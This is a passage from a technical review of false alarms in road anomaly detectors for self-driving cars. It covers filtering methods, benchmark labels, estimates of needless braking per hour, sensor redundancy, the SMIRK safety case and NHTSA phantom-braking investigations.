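The filter drops the component if Δ is below 0.001. Suppose the road is flat, the horizon lies 540 rows above the bottom of the image, and depth rises evenly from 0 at the horizon to 1 at the bottom. Depth then changes by about 0.0019 per row. A manhole cover and its ring have nearly the same middle row, so Δ is close to zero and the filter drops the cover. An upright box 40 rows tall has the depth of its base over its whole height, while the middle of its ring shows road 20 rows above the base, so Δ is 0.037 and the filter keeps the box.

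The threshold is very low. If a marking lies near the edge of the road and its ring is lopsided by a single row, Δ is 0.0019, which is enough for the filter to keep the false alarm. Many markings and shadows probably pass the filter for this reason.

A sheet of metal or a flattened box can be as level with the road as a manhole cover. Varghese and colleagues acknowledge that the depth test doesn't suit flat debris and spills, but they consider these less dangerous than objects that stick out. A sharp piece of flat metal could still damage a tyre. The researchers add that the original anomaly score already catches some flat debris and spills, but the depth filter runs after that score and can discard those detections.

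### Road outlines and CLIP

Another filter asks whether a suspicious patch of road shows something familiar. Yan and Elger (2026), in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, add it to Maskomaly, a detector that reads anomalies from the regions of a trained Mask2Former network. One of the network's queries consistently finds the road. The software draws an outline around that region and fills it in to get a road polygon. Any gap in the road region inside the polygon becomes a candidate:

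candidate = inside the road polygon and not in the road region

A gap may contain a car or a pedestrian rather than an anomaly such as a lost tyre. The software therefore crops each candidate and uses CLIP to compare it with 19 descriptions, one per Cityscapes class, such as "a photo of a normal car on the road". If CLIP's confidence in one of them exceeds 0.8, the candidate counts as known. Otherwise the software gives all its pixels an anomaly score of 0.99.

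| Images | FPR95, Maskomaly | FPR95, with road polygon and CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes LostAndFound, validation | 35.72% | 11.20% |
| Fishyscapes Static, validation | 40.85% | 31.63% |
| Obstacle track, validation | 2.84% | 0.41% |
| Anomaly track, validation | 2.83% | 2.89% |
| RoadAnomaly | 28.87% | 28.89% |

The improvement is large on the images with small obstacles on the road, probably because the method raises the scores of obstacles that Maskomaly scored too low, rather than removing Maskomaly's false alarms. In the formula for the final anomaly map, candidates that CLIP confirms rise to 0.99, and candidates that it rejects keep their Maskomaly score. If the software follows this formula, it can hardly lower any score, so it can't remove a false alarm at a fixed threshold. FPR95 falls because the higher obstacle scores allow a higher threshold, while CLIP prevents known objects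 from rising along with the obstacles.

Yan and Elger did not test the polygon without CLIP, so the contribution of each is unknown. They tested extra descriptions such as "an unexpected object on the road". On Fishyscapes LostAndFound, these raised average precision from 67.4% to 75.0% but left FPR95 at 11.20%.

CLIP could reject a real obstacle that looks like a known class, such as a shop-window dummy or a large toy car. With only the 19 descriptions, it assigns all its confidence to known classes even for an unfamiliar object, as an ordinary segmentation network does. The polygon can also miss an obstacle at the edge of the road, because the obstacle may leave a notch in the road's outline instead of an enclosed gap. In either case the obstacle keeps its Maskomaly score, so a lower threshold might still detect it.

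Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving*, use a road mask to reduce false alarms outside the road. They multiply RbA's anomaly scores by the mask and feed both the masked and the original scores into a fine-tuned version of SAM. They need the original scores because an obstacle can leave a hole in the road mask, and the masked score there is zero. They describe a cleaning step as filling these holes, but the operation they specify, erosion followed by dilation, removes specks of road and leaves holes open.

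The complete system lowers RbA's FPR95 from 6.9% to 4.0% on RoadAnomaly and from 6.3% to 3.5% on Fishyscapes LostAndFound. The road mask seems to account for only a small part of this reduction. Adding the masked scores to a fine-tuned version that already had the original scores lowers the rates from 4.7% to 4.3% and from 5.6% to 4.9%, respectively. The example images show fewer alarms on roadside plants and buildings, which is little evidence of how the system handles markings or shadows on the road.

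### A new kind of object or a new look

A wet road and a person in a costume belong to known classes but look unfamiliar, which machine-learning researchers call covariate shift. A sofa on the road is a semantic shift, because it belongs to none of the known classes. A car with a mattress on its roof combines the two, since the car is a known object and the mattress is not. An ideal detector would give high anomaly scores to the sofa and the mattress and low scores to everything else.

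Gao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Generalize or Detect?*, found that training with outlier data can raise the anomaly scores of familiar objects that look different, such as cars in new colours or pedestrians in unusual clothes. They also found that training a network to cope with new conditions can lower the scores of real anomalies. They measured FPR95 on ACDC-POC, which has 200 photographs of fog, rain, snow and night with artificially added anomalies, and on 240 computer-generated images from the MUAD dataset.

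| Training, all with the DeepLabv3+ network | FPR95, ACDC-POC | FPR95, MUAD |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.5% | 72.8% |
| Changes to colour, sharpness and similar properties | 72.8% | 81.1% |
| RobustNet, designed for new conditions | 62.7% | 58.6% |
| RPL, with outlier data | 1.2% | 24.5% |
| Outlier data and changes to colour and sharpness | 1.3% | 20.4% |
| Method of Gao and colleagues | 1.0% | 18.7% |

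Changing only the colour and sharpness of training images raised FPR95 on both sets. The network became less sensitive to new conditions, but apparently also to new objects, so reaching 95% recall required a lower threshold.

To teach the difference, Gao and colleagues generate training images that contain both kinds of change. They paste the outline of an unfamiliar object into the label map of a Cityscapes scene. An image generator then produces a new image from the altered map and a text prompt that specifies one of 100 cities, the weather and the time of day. Cars, people and road change in appearance but keep their labels, and the pasted object is labelled as new. A filter discards images in which the object is missing or was generated as something from a known class.

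The training loss compares three anomaly scores: u_new for an unfamiliar object, u_known for a known object in the original image, and u_altered for a known object in the generated image. For one set of pixels, it is

max(0, λ₁ − (u_new − u_known)) + max(0, λ₂ − (u_new − u_altered)) + max(0, λ₃ + u_altered − u_known)

The margins λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 in the mask-based version. Suppose a sofa scores 0.9, an ordinary car 0.1 and a repainted car 0.5. The three loss terms are then 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so most of the loss comes from the repainted car scoring higher than the ordinary one. Training reduces the loss mainly by lowering the repainted car's score. Training first adjusts only the formula for the anomaly score, then the network's features as well.

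The mask-based version had an FPR95 of 7.5% on RoadAnomaly, 7.9% on the anomaly track and 0.07% on the obstacle track. All three rates are lower than those of Mask2Anomaly, which has the same network design. Gao and colleagues also trained Mask2Anomaly on their generated images, using its own training procedure.

| Training | RoadAnomaly | Anomaly track, validation | Obstacle track, validation |
|---|---|---|---|
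| Mask2Anomaly | 13.45% | 3.30% | 0.30% |
| Mask2Anomaly with the generated images | 22.38% | 1.55% | 0.12% |
| Generated images and the new training | 7.54% | 1.04% | 0.14% |

The generated images alone raised the false positive rate on RoadAnomaly by almost nine points. Gao and colleagues call the change a consistent improvement, which is true of average precision but not of FPR95. The images raised RPL's false positive rate even more, from 7.2% to 23.9% on the validation images of the anomaly track. More varied training images therefore do not reduce false alarms unless the detector also learns how to treat familiar objects with a new appearance.

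A further test kept the new training method and changed only the training images. FPR95 on RoadAnomaly was 10.3% when new objects were added to otherwise unaltered scenes, and 7.5% when the generator also altered the rest of the scene. This supports the idea that some false alarms come from unfamiliar appearance, although RoadAnomaly is a small dataset.

These rates cover all ordinary pixels together. For repainted cars and unusual clothing, Gao and colleagues show example images in which their method gives lower scores than RPL. The image generator often fails on distant scenes, small objects and text, so it may be a poor source of examples of painted words or faraway vehicles.

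Later detectors, including the system of Zheng and colleagues on RoadAnomaly and SAFe on the anomaly track, have reached lower false positive rates without this kind of training. Both use large pretrained vision models, but they also differ from the earlier detectors in network and scoring method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining.

### How the labels decide what counts as a false alarm

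For some objects, whether an alarm is false depends on the annotators' rule. Chan and colleagues point out that the boundary between cars, vans and rickshaws is unclear. Marking a rickshaw is a false positive if it counts as a car, while failing to mark it is a miss if it counts as an anomaly. In a hypothetical image, a rickshaw covers 3% of the pixels and a fallen ladder 1%. One detector marks both objects and another marks only the ladder, with no other alarms. If the rickshaw counts as a car, the first detector has a false positive rate of about 3% and the second has no false positives. If it counts as an anomaly, the first makes no errors and the second misses three quarters of the anomalous pixels.

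| Label for the rickshaw | Detector that marks both | Detector that marks only the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Known class | 100% recall, 3.0% false positive rate | 100% recall, no false positives |
| Anomaly | 100% recall, no false positives | 25% recall, no false positives |
| Void | 100% recall, no false positives | 100% recall, no false positives |

Each detector is better under one rule, and the void label removes the difference between them from the results. ISSU applies this label to auto-rickshaws, and RoadAnomaly21 applies it to cases that a strong domain shift makes ambiguous. Void labels avoid penalising a detector for a debatable answer, but they exclude some of the unusual examples of known classes on which false alarms seem most likely. The published false positive rates on the anomaly track may therefore be too low for streets with many unusual vehicles such as auto-rickshaws.

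Labels can also contradict the training data. The original LostAndFound labels count children and bicycles as anomalies, although both occur in the Cityscapes training images. A detector that correctly recognises a child as a person would be scored as missing an anomaly. Chan and colleagues removed these images and others with invalid labels, which reduced the test set from 1,203 images to 1,043.

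For braking, an object's class matters less than its position. A rickshaw stopped in the car's lane is a reason to brake under any of the three rules, while an alarm on a parked one could cause needless braking even if the benchmark counts it as correct. The obstacle track takes more account of position, because its labelling rule treats any object on the road as an obstacle, whether or not its class is known. But all of its obstacles would also count as anomalies, so the track does not test how detectors respond to unusual cars or people in the lane.

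## From false pixels to braking commands: a calculation

A few false pixels alone would not make a car brake. A driving system would normally group the marked pixels into components, track each component over several frames, estimate the object's position, and brake only if the car is about to hit it. Each step can remove false alarms, but it can also discard a real obstacle or delay the response to it. No production vehicle is known to run one of the published detectors, so nobody knows how many of the detectors' false alarms would pass every step. However, published counts of false components can be used to estimate how many the later steps would have to remove.

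### From pixels to patches

On average, the road fills 39% of an image in RoadObstacle21. In an image of two million pixels with that share of road, an FPR95 of 0.8%, which maximized entropy reached in 2021, means about 6,250 false pixels. An FPR95 of 0.05%, the rate of RbA with OoDDINO, means about 390. These pixel counts don't determine how many false objects a driving system would detect.

| Arrangement of the false pixels | 6,250 pixels | 390 pixels |
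|---|---|---|
| All isolated | 6,250 specks | 390 specks |
| Patches of about 50 pixels | 125 patches | 8 patches |
| One square patch | 79 pixels wide | 20 pixels wide |

The obstacle track discards predicted components under 50 pixels, which would remove all isolated specks. A single patch would remain in either case, and its size would be plausible, since the labelled obstacles in RoadObstacle21 range from 18 to 77,435 pixels. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, which is reasonable for a camera of this resolution, a box half a metre across is 20 pixels wide at 50 metres. A detector with an FPR95 of 0.05% could therefore show a false box 50 metres ahead in every image, while one with 0.8% might produce only specks that a simple filter removes.

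The rate is also an average over the whole test set. The same 390 false pixels per image could come from 39,000 in one image out of a hundred and none in the other 99. A car would then have to handle a false obstacle in one image instead of in all hundred.

### False components on RoadObstacle21

Chan and colleagues counted false components in their 2021 comparison. In the table below, a component is false if at most half of it lies on a labelled obstacle, and an obstacle is missed if its overlap with the predictions is at most half. The counts of missed obstacles are out of 388 and come from the runs with the 50-pixel filter.

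| Detector | FPR95 | False components, all sizes | False components, 50 pixels or more | Missed obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 16.6% | 9,624 | 1,503 | 326 |
| Embedding density | 46.4% | 33,598 | 11,037 | 244 |
| Image resynthesis | 4.7% | 7,003 | 773 | 334 |
| Road inpainting | 47.1% | 4,789 | 586 | 131 |
| SynBoost | 3.1% | 1,432 | 363 | 185 |
| Maximized entropy | 0.8% | 758 | 158 | 177 |

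For maximized entropy, the size filter removed 600 of 758 false components, leaving about one for every two images. On these images, the number of missed obstacles was 177 with and without the filter. But Chan and colleagues chose the 50-pixel limit based on the sizes of the labelled obstacles. A vehicle maker would have to choose a limit without knowing what will lie on the road, and a small object far away might fall below that limit.

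FPR95 predicts these false component counts poorly. Road inpainting has about 15 times SynBoost's FPR95 but only 1.6 times as many false components. This is partly because the component counts use the threshold that gives the best pixel-wise F1, not the one that gives 95% recall.

The difference between the two thresholds is large even for maximized entropy, the best detector in the table. Its best F1 is 79.6%, and obstacles cover about 2,400 pixels of an average image. Even if it found every obstacle pixel, it could produce at most about 1,230 false pixels per image and still reach that F1. At 95% recall it produces about 6,250. The additional false pixels could form new components, enlarge existing ones or join several into one, so there are probably more than 158 false components at 95% recall, but the pixel rate is not enough to calculate how many more.

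Some of the 158 false components would also justify braking, because a component that covers a whole obstacle and a slightly larger area of road beside it counts as false under the half-overlap rule. When the rule requires only that more than a quarter of the component lie on an obstacle, 151 false components remain, with 136 missed obstacles. 151 is closer to the number of components that would cause needless braking, so the hourly calculation below starts from it.

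### Judging whole segments

A filter can use more than size. *Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation* (Chan, Uhlemeyer and colleagues, 2022) added a second classifier, called a "meta classifier", to the maximized entropy method. This logistic regression uses a component's shape, its location and the spread of the class probabilities inside it to predict whether the component is a false alarm, and if so, the software discards it. The paper tested this on the cleaned LostAndFound images, which contain about 1,700 obstacles, and counted a component as false only if it touched no obstacle.

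| Threshold on the anomaly score | False, no filter | Missed, no filter | False, with filter | Missed, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 8,068 | 191 | 290 | 308 |
| 0.40 | 4,035 | 289 | 251 | 359 |
| 0.50 | 1,215 | 415 | 145 | 447 |
| 0.60 | 327 | 613 | 49 | 619 |
| 0.70 | 135 | 879 | 21 | 881 |

Raising the threshold also removes false components, but it causes the detector to miss many more obstacles than filtering does. At a threshold of 0.60 without the filter, the detector leaves 327 false components and misses 613 obstacles. At 0.30 with the filter, it leaves 290 false components and misses 308 obstacles. On these images, a low threshold followed by a good filter is therefore better than a high threshold alone. The advantage could be smaller on roads unlike those used to fit the filter.

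The lowest count in the table, 21 false components in 1,043 images, comes with 881 missed obstacles, about half of the total. At a threshold of 0.30, the filter removes 7,778 false components but also discards 117 real obstacles that the detector had found.

A different approach is to begin with whole segments instead of filtering groups of pixels afterwards. Shoeb, Nayal and colleagues (2024), in *Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios*, describe LR, the detector mentioned earlier for its FPR95 of 100% on LostAndFound. LR prompts the outlining model SAM with a regular grid of points, and SAM returns a set of segments. LR represents each segment as a vector of 2,048 numbers and compares it with 10,000 reference segments of free road and 10,000 of obstacles, all recorded by a test vehicle. It averages the similarity to the five closest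 references in each group and marks the segment as an obstacle if

similarity to obstacles / similarity to free road ≥ 1

The researchers present this as a method without a manually chosen threshold, though the 1 is also a threshold. The method assumes beforehand that obstacle and free road are equally likely, and they acknowledge that this overestimates obstacles, which are rare. They accept the bias for safety, but it would cause more false alarms on an empty road.

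On RoadObstacle21, an average of 81.9% of each region that LR marks lies on a real obstacle, compared with 72.2% for UNO and 62.6% for maximized entropy in 2021. LR's component F1 is 78.4%, slightly above UNO's 77.7%. The paper does not report the number of false regions. If every region lay wholly on or wholly off an obstacle, and each obstacle that LR found had exactly one region, LR's two figures would imply about 65 false regions in 327 images. The same calculation gives 111 for maximized entropy, but the actual number is 158, so 65 is probably too low.

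The drawback is again missed obstacles. SAM doesn't return a separate segment for some small objects, often because they lie between the grid points, and LR then treats them as road. On LostAndFound this happens to more than 5% of the obstacles, so no useful threshold reaches 95% recall.

FPR95 is also a poor guide to false objects for a variant of LR that estimates the two groups with a different statistical model. The variant's FPR95 on RoadObstacle21 is 33.7%, about 200 times UNO's, but on average 77.5% of each region it marks lies on an obstacle, a higher share than for UNO.

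### False components per hour

Maximized entropy's 151 false components in 327 images amount to 0.46 per image. Assume that a car analyses ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, and that its roads resemble those in RoadObstacle21. The detector then produces

151 / 327 × 36,000 ≈ 16,600 false components per hour

Suppose, for illustration, that the maker accepts one needless braking per 1,000 hours of driving. This target isn't especially strict, since a million cars that each drove 300 hours a year would together still brake needlessly 300,000 times a year. To meet the target, the later steps could let only one in 16.6 million false components lead to braking.

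The next table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last two rows, which use other detectors or test images.

| Assumption | False components per hour | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 16,600 | 16.6 million |
| 30 images a second | 49,900 | 50 million |
| One image every 1.07 seconds | 1,550 | 1.6 million |
| No size filter, half-overlap count | 83,400 | 83 million |
| Roads with a hundredth as many false components | 166 | 166,000 |
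| LR, rough estimate of 65 false regions | 7,200 | 7 million |
| Meta classifier at 0.70 on LostAndFound | 725 | 725,000 |

Chan and colleagues measured the 1.07 seconds for maximized entropy on a workstation graphics card, so the assumed rate of ten images a second requires faster hardware or a smaller network. A slower system produces fewer false components per hour, but it also checks the road less often.

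The assumption about the roads is the weakest. RoadObstacle21 includes gravel, cracked asphalt, wet leaves and reflected sunlight, and Chan and colleagues note that cracks and leaves may trigger false positives. A clean motorway could easily have a hundredth as many false positives. The images also come from only eight settings, so one difficult surface might account for most of the 151.

At ten images a second, 327 images amount to 33 seconds of driving, which is too little to show that a detector meets the target, even if it produces no false components. By the usual statistical rule, an event that never occurs in n independent trials could still have a rate of up to about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 327 images, that means up to 0.9% of images could contain a false component, or about 330 per hour. To support a claim of one needless braking per 1,000 hours, a maker would need about 3,000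 hours of driving with no needless braking.

### Five frames in a row

The figure of 16,600 counts appearances in single images, and a driving system would usually wait for an object to appear in several. How many false alarms this removes depends on whether they come back. Let N be the number of false components per hour and q the chance that a false component in one frame reappears in the next, close to where the tracking software expects it. If q is the same for all of them, N(1 − q) are new each hour, and the number that last for at least k frames is

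false tracks per hour = N (1 − q) q^(k − 1)

With N = 16,600, the formula gives these values:

| Chance of reappearing, q | 3 frames | 5 frames | 10 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.0002 | Practically none |
| 10% | 150 | 1.5 | 0.00001 |
| 50% | 2,100 | 520 | 16 |
| 90% | 1,350 | 1,090 | 640 |

Requiring a track of five frames removes almost all random errors. If false components are equally likely to fall anywhere on the road, and the software accepts a match only within a hundredth of the road's area, then q is about 0.5%. A false five-frame track would then occur about once in 130,000 hours, far less often than the target of one per 1,000 hours, which requires q to be below about 1.6%.

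Unlike a random error, a shadow can trigger a false detection that persists across many frames. If the detector marks a tree's shadow from 60 metres away until the car is 15 metres from it, the shadow stays marked for 1.5 seconds at 30 m/s, or 15 frames, so it passes the five-frame test just as a real box would. The same applies to a worn arrow or a manhole cover, unless a depth or road filter like those described earlier removes it first.

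Real false alarms are probably a mixture of the two. Suppose 99% are random and 1% come from shadows and markings that stay in view for 15 frames. The five-frame rule removes nearly all of the random ones. The remaining 166 appearances per hour come from about 11 shadows and markings, all of which pass the rule. The rule therefore reduces 16,600 false components per hour to about 11 false objects, but the target is still 11,000 times lower. Requiring ten frames instead of five would not remove any of them.

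The car also keeps moving during the wait. If an obstacle comes into view just after the camera has taken an image, the fifth image of it comes half a second later at ten images a second. In that time the car travels 15 metres at 30 m/s (108 km/h), or 7 metres at 50 km/h.

Losing those 15 metres can prevent the car from stopping in time. Braking at 8 m/s², a car needs 56 metres to stop from 30 m/s. If the detector first marks an obstacle at 60 metres and the car brakes at once, it stops 4 metres short. If the car waits for five frames, it begins to brake at 45 metres and hits the obstacle at 13.4 m/s, or 48 km/h. A camera that takes 30 frames a second would cut the wait to a sixth of a second, but successive frames would be more alike, so more false alarms would persist from one to the next.

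The rule can also discard real obstacles. At the quarter-overlap setting, maximized entropy finds 252 of 388 obstacles, or 65%. If it had an independent 65% chance of finding an obstacle in each frame, it would find the obstacle in five frames in a row only 12% of the time. Accepting four frames out of five would raise this to 43%. In practice the detector probably finds some obstacles in nearly every frame and misses others in nearly every frame. The rule would discard the first group less often than these figures suggest, and it could not recover the second.

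### Ghosts, misses and independent sensors

A persistent false alarm causes braking only if the car's software places it in the car's path. Suppose a third of the false tracks lie there and the rest are in other lanes or on the hard shoulder. With a 90% chance of reappearing and the five-frame rule, about 360 false objects per hour would remain in the path. The software would still have to reject all but one in 360,000 of these objects, none of which the camera's anomaly scores had filtered out.

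*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) treats detection errors as faults of the whole sensing system. Its model defines a safe distance between road users and requires a car to brake when the distance becomes unsafe. A safety-critical "miss" is a dangerous situation that the sensing system classifies as safe, and a "ghost" is a safe situation that it classifies as dangerous. Under this definition, a false detection on the road is not a ghost while it is too far ahead to require a response from the car.

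Waiting adds slightly more stopping distance in the model, where a car may accelerate during its response time. At 30 m/s, a car that accelerates at 2 m/s² for half a second and then brakes at 8 m/s² needs 75 metres to stop. Immediate braking takes 56 metres, so in the worst case the five-frame rule adds 19 metres instead of 15.

Their remedy is to build the sensing system from three sub-systems with nearly independent errors. The benefit is easiest to see with numbers. Assume that each sub-system decides every half-second whether an object is in the path, giving 7,200 decisions per hour, and that each wrongly reports an object with probability p. If the car brakes when at least two of the three agree, the rate of needless braking is about

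7,200 × 3p² per hour

With a limit of one needless braking per 1,000 hours, p can then be at most 0.02%, or about 1.5 false objects per hour from each sub-system. A sub-system acting alone would have to produce 1,500 times fewer false objects to meet the same limit. The next table compares the two-of-three rule with two alternatives, assuming that each sub-system also misses 5% of real obstacles.

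| The car brakes if | Needless braking | Missed obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Any one sub-system reports an object | 4.6 per hour | 0.01% |
| Two of three agree | 1 per 1,000 hours | 0.7% |
| All three agree | 1 per 14 million hours | 14.3% |

Two-of-three agreement is the only rule here that reduces both kinds of error compared with a single sub-system. A camera with 360 false objects per hour would remove most of this advantage, because it would agree by chance with almost any false object from another sub-system. The other two sub-systems would each have to stay below about one false object per 100 hours.

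Independence also makes testing feasible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that validating the complete sensing system directly could take 3.3 million cars driving for a year. A sub-system error that occurs 1.5 times per hour shows up within a day of test driving. But testing sub-systems separately does not measure how often they fail together. If 1% of each sub-system's false objects also appeared in each of the others, the two-of-three rule would let through about 47 needless brakings per 1,000 hours instead of one. Two cameras looking at the same shadow would probably share far more than 1% of their false objects. A camera and a LiDAR should share fewer, since a shadow has no height for the laser to measure.

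*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) likewise argues against judging one sensor in isolation. It counts a sensing failure as meaningful only if it would prevent the vehicle from complying with a verifiable safety model. Most false pixels and most false components would not count under this rule. However, the rule suits missed obstacles better than false detections. In the safe-distance model, a following driver must leave enough room for the car ahead to brake hard, so a car that brakes for a shadow might comply with the model and still be hit from behind.

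### The limit in the SMIRK safety case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) sets a numerical limit on false positives for a braking system called SMIRK, an open-source research system that brakes for pedestrians on country roads. SMIRK exists only in simulation, and its developers state that it should not be used in a real vehicle. They still wrote a full safety case for its machine-learning component, and engineers from the automotive industry reviewed the requirements.

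In their hazard analysis, SMIRK's developers rate a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, with a high risk of death. But they rate its controllability as high, because the driver can still brake. Needless braking, which they call ghost braking, can also be fatal, and they rate its controllability as very low because the driver would have no chance to counteract it. SMIRK always brakes with full force. A low false positive rate is therefore a safety requirement.

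When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car would reach in less than four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image at that position for a pedestrian. Shadows and painted arrows should produce no radar echo of their own, so they would rarely trigger this check. The main concern is that the network misclassifies an animal or a traffic cone on a collision course as a pedestrian.

To prevent this, SMIRK includes an anomaly detector, which rejects camera input unlike the training data. The developers assume that other systems in the car would handle large animals and other hazards. An alarm from SMIRK's detector stops the system from braking, the opposite of a road anomaly detector's effect. A false alarm could therefore make SMIRK ignore a real pedestrian in unusual clothing. The consequences of a false positive rate depend on how the rest of the software responds to an anomaly.

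For objects that meet the four-second condition, SMIRK's requirements allow at most 0.1% false positives per image within 80 metres. Maximized entropy's 0.46 false components per image is about 460 times that limit. The meta classifier's best result, 21 false components in 1,043 images, is about 20 times the limit. These comparisons are rough, because SMIRK's limit applies to false pedestrians at places where radar has already detected something, while the benchmark counts false obstacles anywhere on the road.

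SMIRK is also required to miss a pedestrian in no more than one image in 99% of five-image sequences, taken at ten images per second. A separate requirement allows a false negative rate of 7% within 50 metres. If misses were independent, a 7% rate would meet the five-image requirement in only about 96% of sequences, so the five-image requirement is stricter.

If a false positive on a single image could trigger the brakes, the 0.1% limit would be too loose to keep needless braking to once per 1,000 hours. Applied to every image at ten per second, it would allow 36 false positives per hour. The four-second condition excludes most images, but to meet the target, the radar could pass on only one image per hour showing an object other than a pedestrian. One approach lasting the full four seconds produces 40 images, so the car could meet such an object only once in 40 hours.

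## Phantom braking in vehicles on the road

Needless braking occurs on public roads, and the main US record of it comes from defect investigations by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). These cover both adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows for traffic while switched on, and automatic emergency braking (AEB), which intervenes only when it predicts an imminent collision. None of the vehicles is known to run a published anomaly detector, so any link between this braking and those detectors' false alarms is an inference.

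### The Tesla inquiry

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022), which opened the inquiry on 16 February, records 354 complaints about Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. Drivers reported that their cars braked suddenly at highway speed, apparently at random and often several times in one drive.

NHTSA closed the inquiry on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla. By then it covered 695,000 vehicles. NHTSA's closing document, *ODI Resume* (2026), lists 1,182 complaints to the agency and 25,731 reports from Tesla, or 25,900 without duplicates. It also lists 3,547 unique vehicle identification numbers, but the agency does not explain how they relate to the total. The share of cars affected would be 3.7% if every report concerned a different car, or 0.5% if all the reports came from those 3,547 cars, at about seven reports per car.

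In a typical complaint, the car slowed by 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) over one to three seconds with no vehicle ahead in its lane. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes. NHTSA identified no collisions. The braking came from Tesla's driver-assistance systems (cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving), and the agency treated it as separate from automatic emergency braking (AEB).

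Those ranges do not show how hard the cars braked. A loss of 10 mph over three seconds is a gentle 1.5 m/s², while a loss of 20 mph in one second is 8.9 m/s², close to the hardest braking a car can manage on dry asphalt. In *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024), NHTSA asked Tesla for the peak and average deceleration in 148 video clips already judged to show false-positive slowdowns. The closing document does not include those values.

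Many complaints described fast roads in sunshine with shadows on the surface, which fits the false alarms that camera-based detectors raise on shadows. But drivers tend to use cruise control on fast roads, and sunny roads usually have shadows. To show that shadows raise the risk, NHTSA would need to know how much ordinary driving takes place in the same conditions. If 70% of complaints came from sunny roads with shadows and 60% of the distance driven was on such roads, the complaint rate per mile there would be about 1.6 times the rate elsewhere. If 70% of the distance was also on such roads, the two rates would be equal.

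Another possible cause is Tesla's switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. NHTSA found that some behaviour in Tesla's complaint and field data coincided with the switch. Radar could have helped the cars reject shadows as obstacles. The timing alone doesn't establish that the switch was the cause, because the software that interpreted the camera images may have changed as well.

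Tesla released two software updates in February and March 2022 to address unexpected deceleration. NHTSA later recorded 45 incidents reported in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The updates may have helped, but they do not seem to have ended the complaints quickly. NHTSA's closing document lists 314 complaints when the inquiry opened, although the opening notice gave 354. By the closing document's count, 868 of the final 1,182 complaints arrived after the opening. If the yearly figures also count complaints to NHTSA, about 800 of those 868 arrived before 2024. Some of them may describe braking that happened before the updates.

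NHTSA said it closed the inquiry partly because the demonstrated hazard to drivers was low. It added that closing the inquiry did not rule out a safety-related defect.

### Daimler's trucks

NHTSA opened an inquiry into Daimler Truck North America's AEB on 26 May 2023, with 18 complaints about Freightliner Cascadia trucks. The inquiry has produced reports of crashes. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2023) describes braking that ranged from a brief, partial application to a complete stop in the travel lane.

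NHTSA also tested one of the trucks, and it braked hard as it approached a steel trench plate, which road crews lay over excavations. Daimler replied that the plate did not represent real-world driving. Still, the test shows that the truck can brake hard for an object it could safely drive over. It also shows why the choice of sensor matters, because a flat steel plate can reflect radar strongly, while a shadow can mislead only the camera.

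On 23 October 2025, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, the more detailed stage that follows a preliminary evaluation. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) estimates that 250,000 trucks are affected and counts 347 reports, of which 24 involve a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death. NHTSA describes these as reports that "may relate to the alleged defect", so it has not established that false braking caused each crash. The document's table lists one report with a fatality but gives the number of fatalities as zero.

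Daimler told the agency that the vast majority of false activations are very short and reduce speed by 5 mph. This could well be true even though 7% of the reports involve a crash, because drivers have little reason to report briefly slowing by 5 mph.

NHTSA's inquiry found similar failure rates for three versions of Daimler's Detroit Assurance system, but a significantly lower claim rate for Wabco OnGuard on the same truck models and model years. Since the vehicles are alike, the difference probably has something to do with the braking systems. It could also arise because the fleets that chose each system drive on different roads or report problems differently.

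In April 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026) asked Daimler for any requirements for two measures that researchers use to evaluate detectors: the false positive rate and the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. The agency also asked how the system handles false target tracks, how hard it can brake, and whether a driver must release the accelerator before pressing it to override the braking. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA25006-01* (2026) extended Daimler's deadline for answering these questions to 13 July 2026. The investigation was still active in November 2026, according to *NHTSA*, an article in the truckers' trade magazine Land Line.

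### Honda, Nissan and Paccar

NHTSA has also investigated AEB in passenger cars. It opened an inquiry into Honda in 2024 and later upgraded it to an engineering analysis of the Insight and Passport from model years 2019 to 2023. TFLcar's *NHTSA Intensifies Investigation Into Honda Insight, Passport Over Automatic Braking System Problem* reports three crashes, two with alleged injuries. Honda suggested some customers might not have understood the system's limits. Its dealers could not reproduce the braking and told customers it was normal. Failure to reproduce the braking is weak evidence against a defect if the braking depends on a particular road, angle or light.

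The Nissan inquiry began in 2019 and concerns the Rogue, then the company's best-selling model. Claims Journal's *U.S. Probes Nissan’s Top Model Over Sudden Unintended Braking* reports 14 crashes and five injuries linked to braking with no obstruction ahead. Nissan had already offered owners a free software update, and NHTSA set out to examine whether the update was adequate.

| Inquiry | System that braked | Vehicles | Reports | Reports per 1,000 vehicles | Reported crashes | Crashes per 100 reports |
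|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, at closure in 2026 | Cruise control, Autopilot, Full Self-Driving | 695,000 | 25,900 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| Daimler, at upgrade in 2025 | AEB | 250,000 | 347 | 1.4 | 24 | 6.9 |
| Honda, at upgrade | AEB | 295,125 | 475 | 1.6 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Nissan, at opening in 2019 | AEB | Over 550,000 | Over 840 | 1.5 | 14 | 1.7 |

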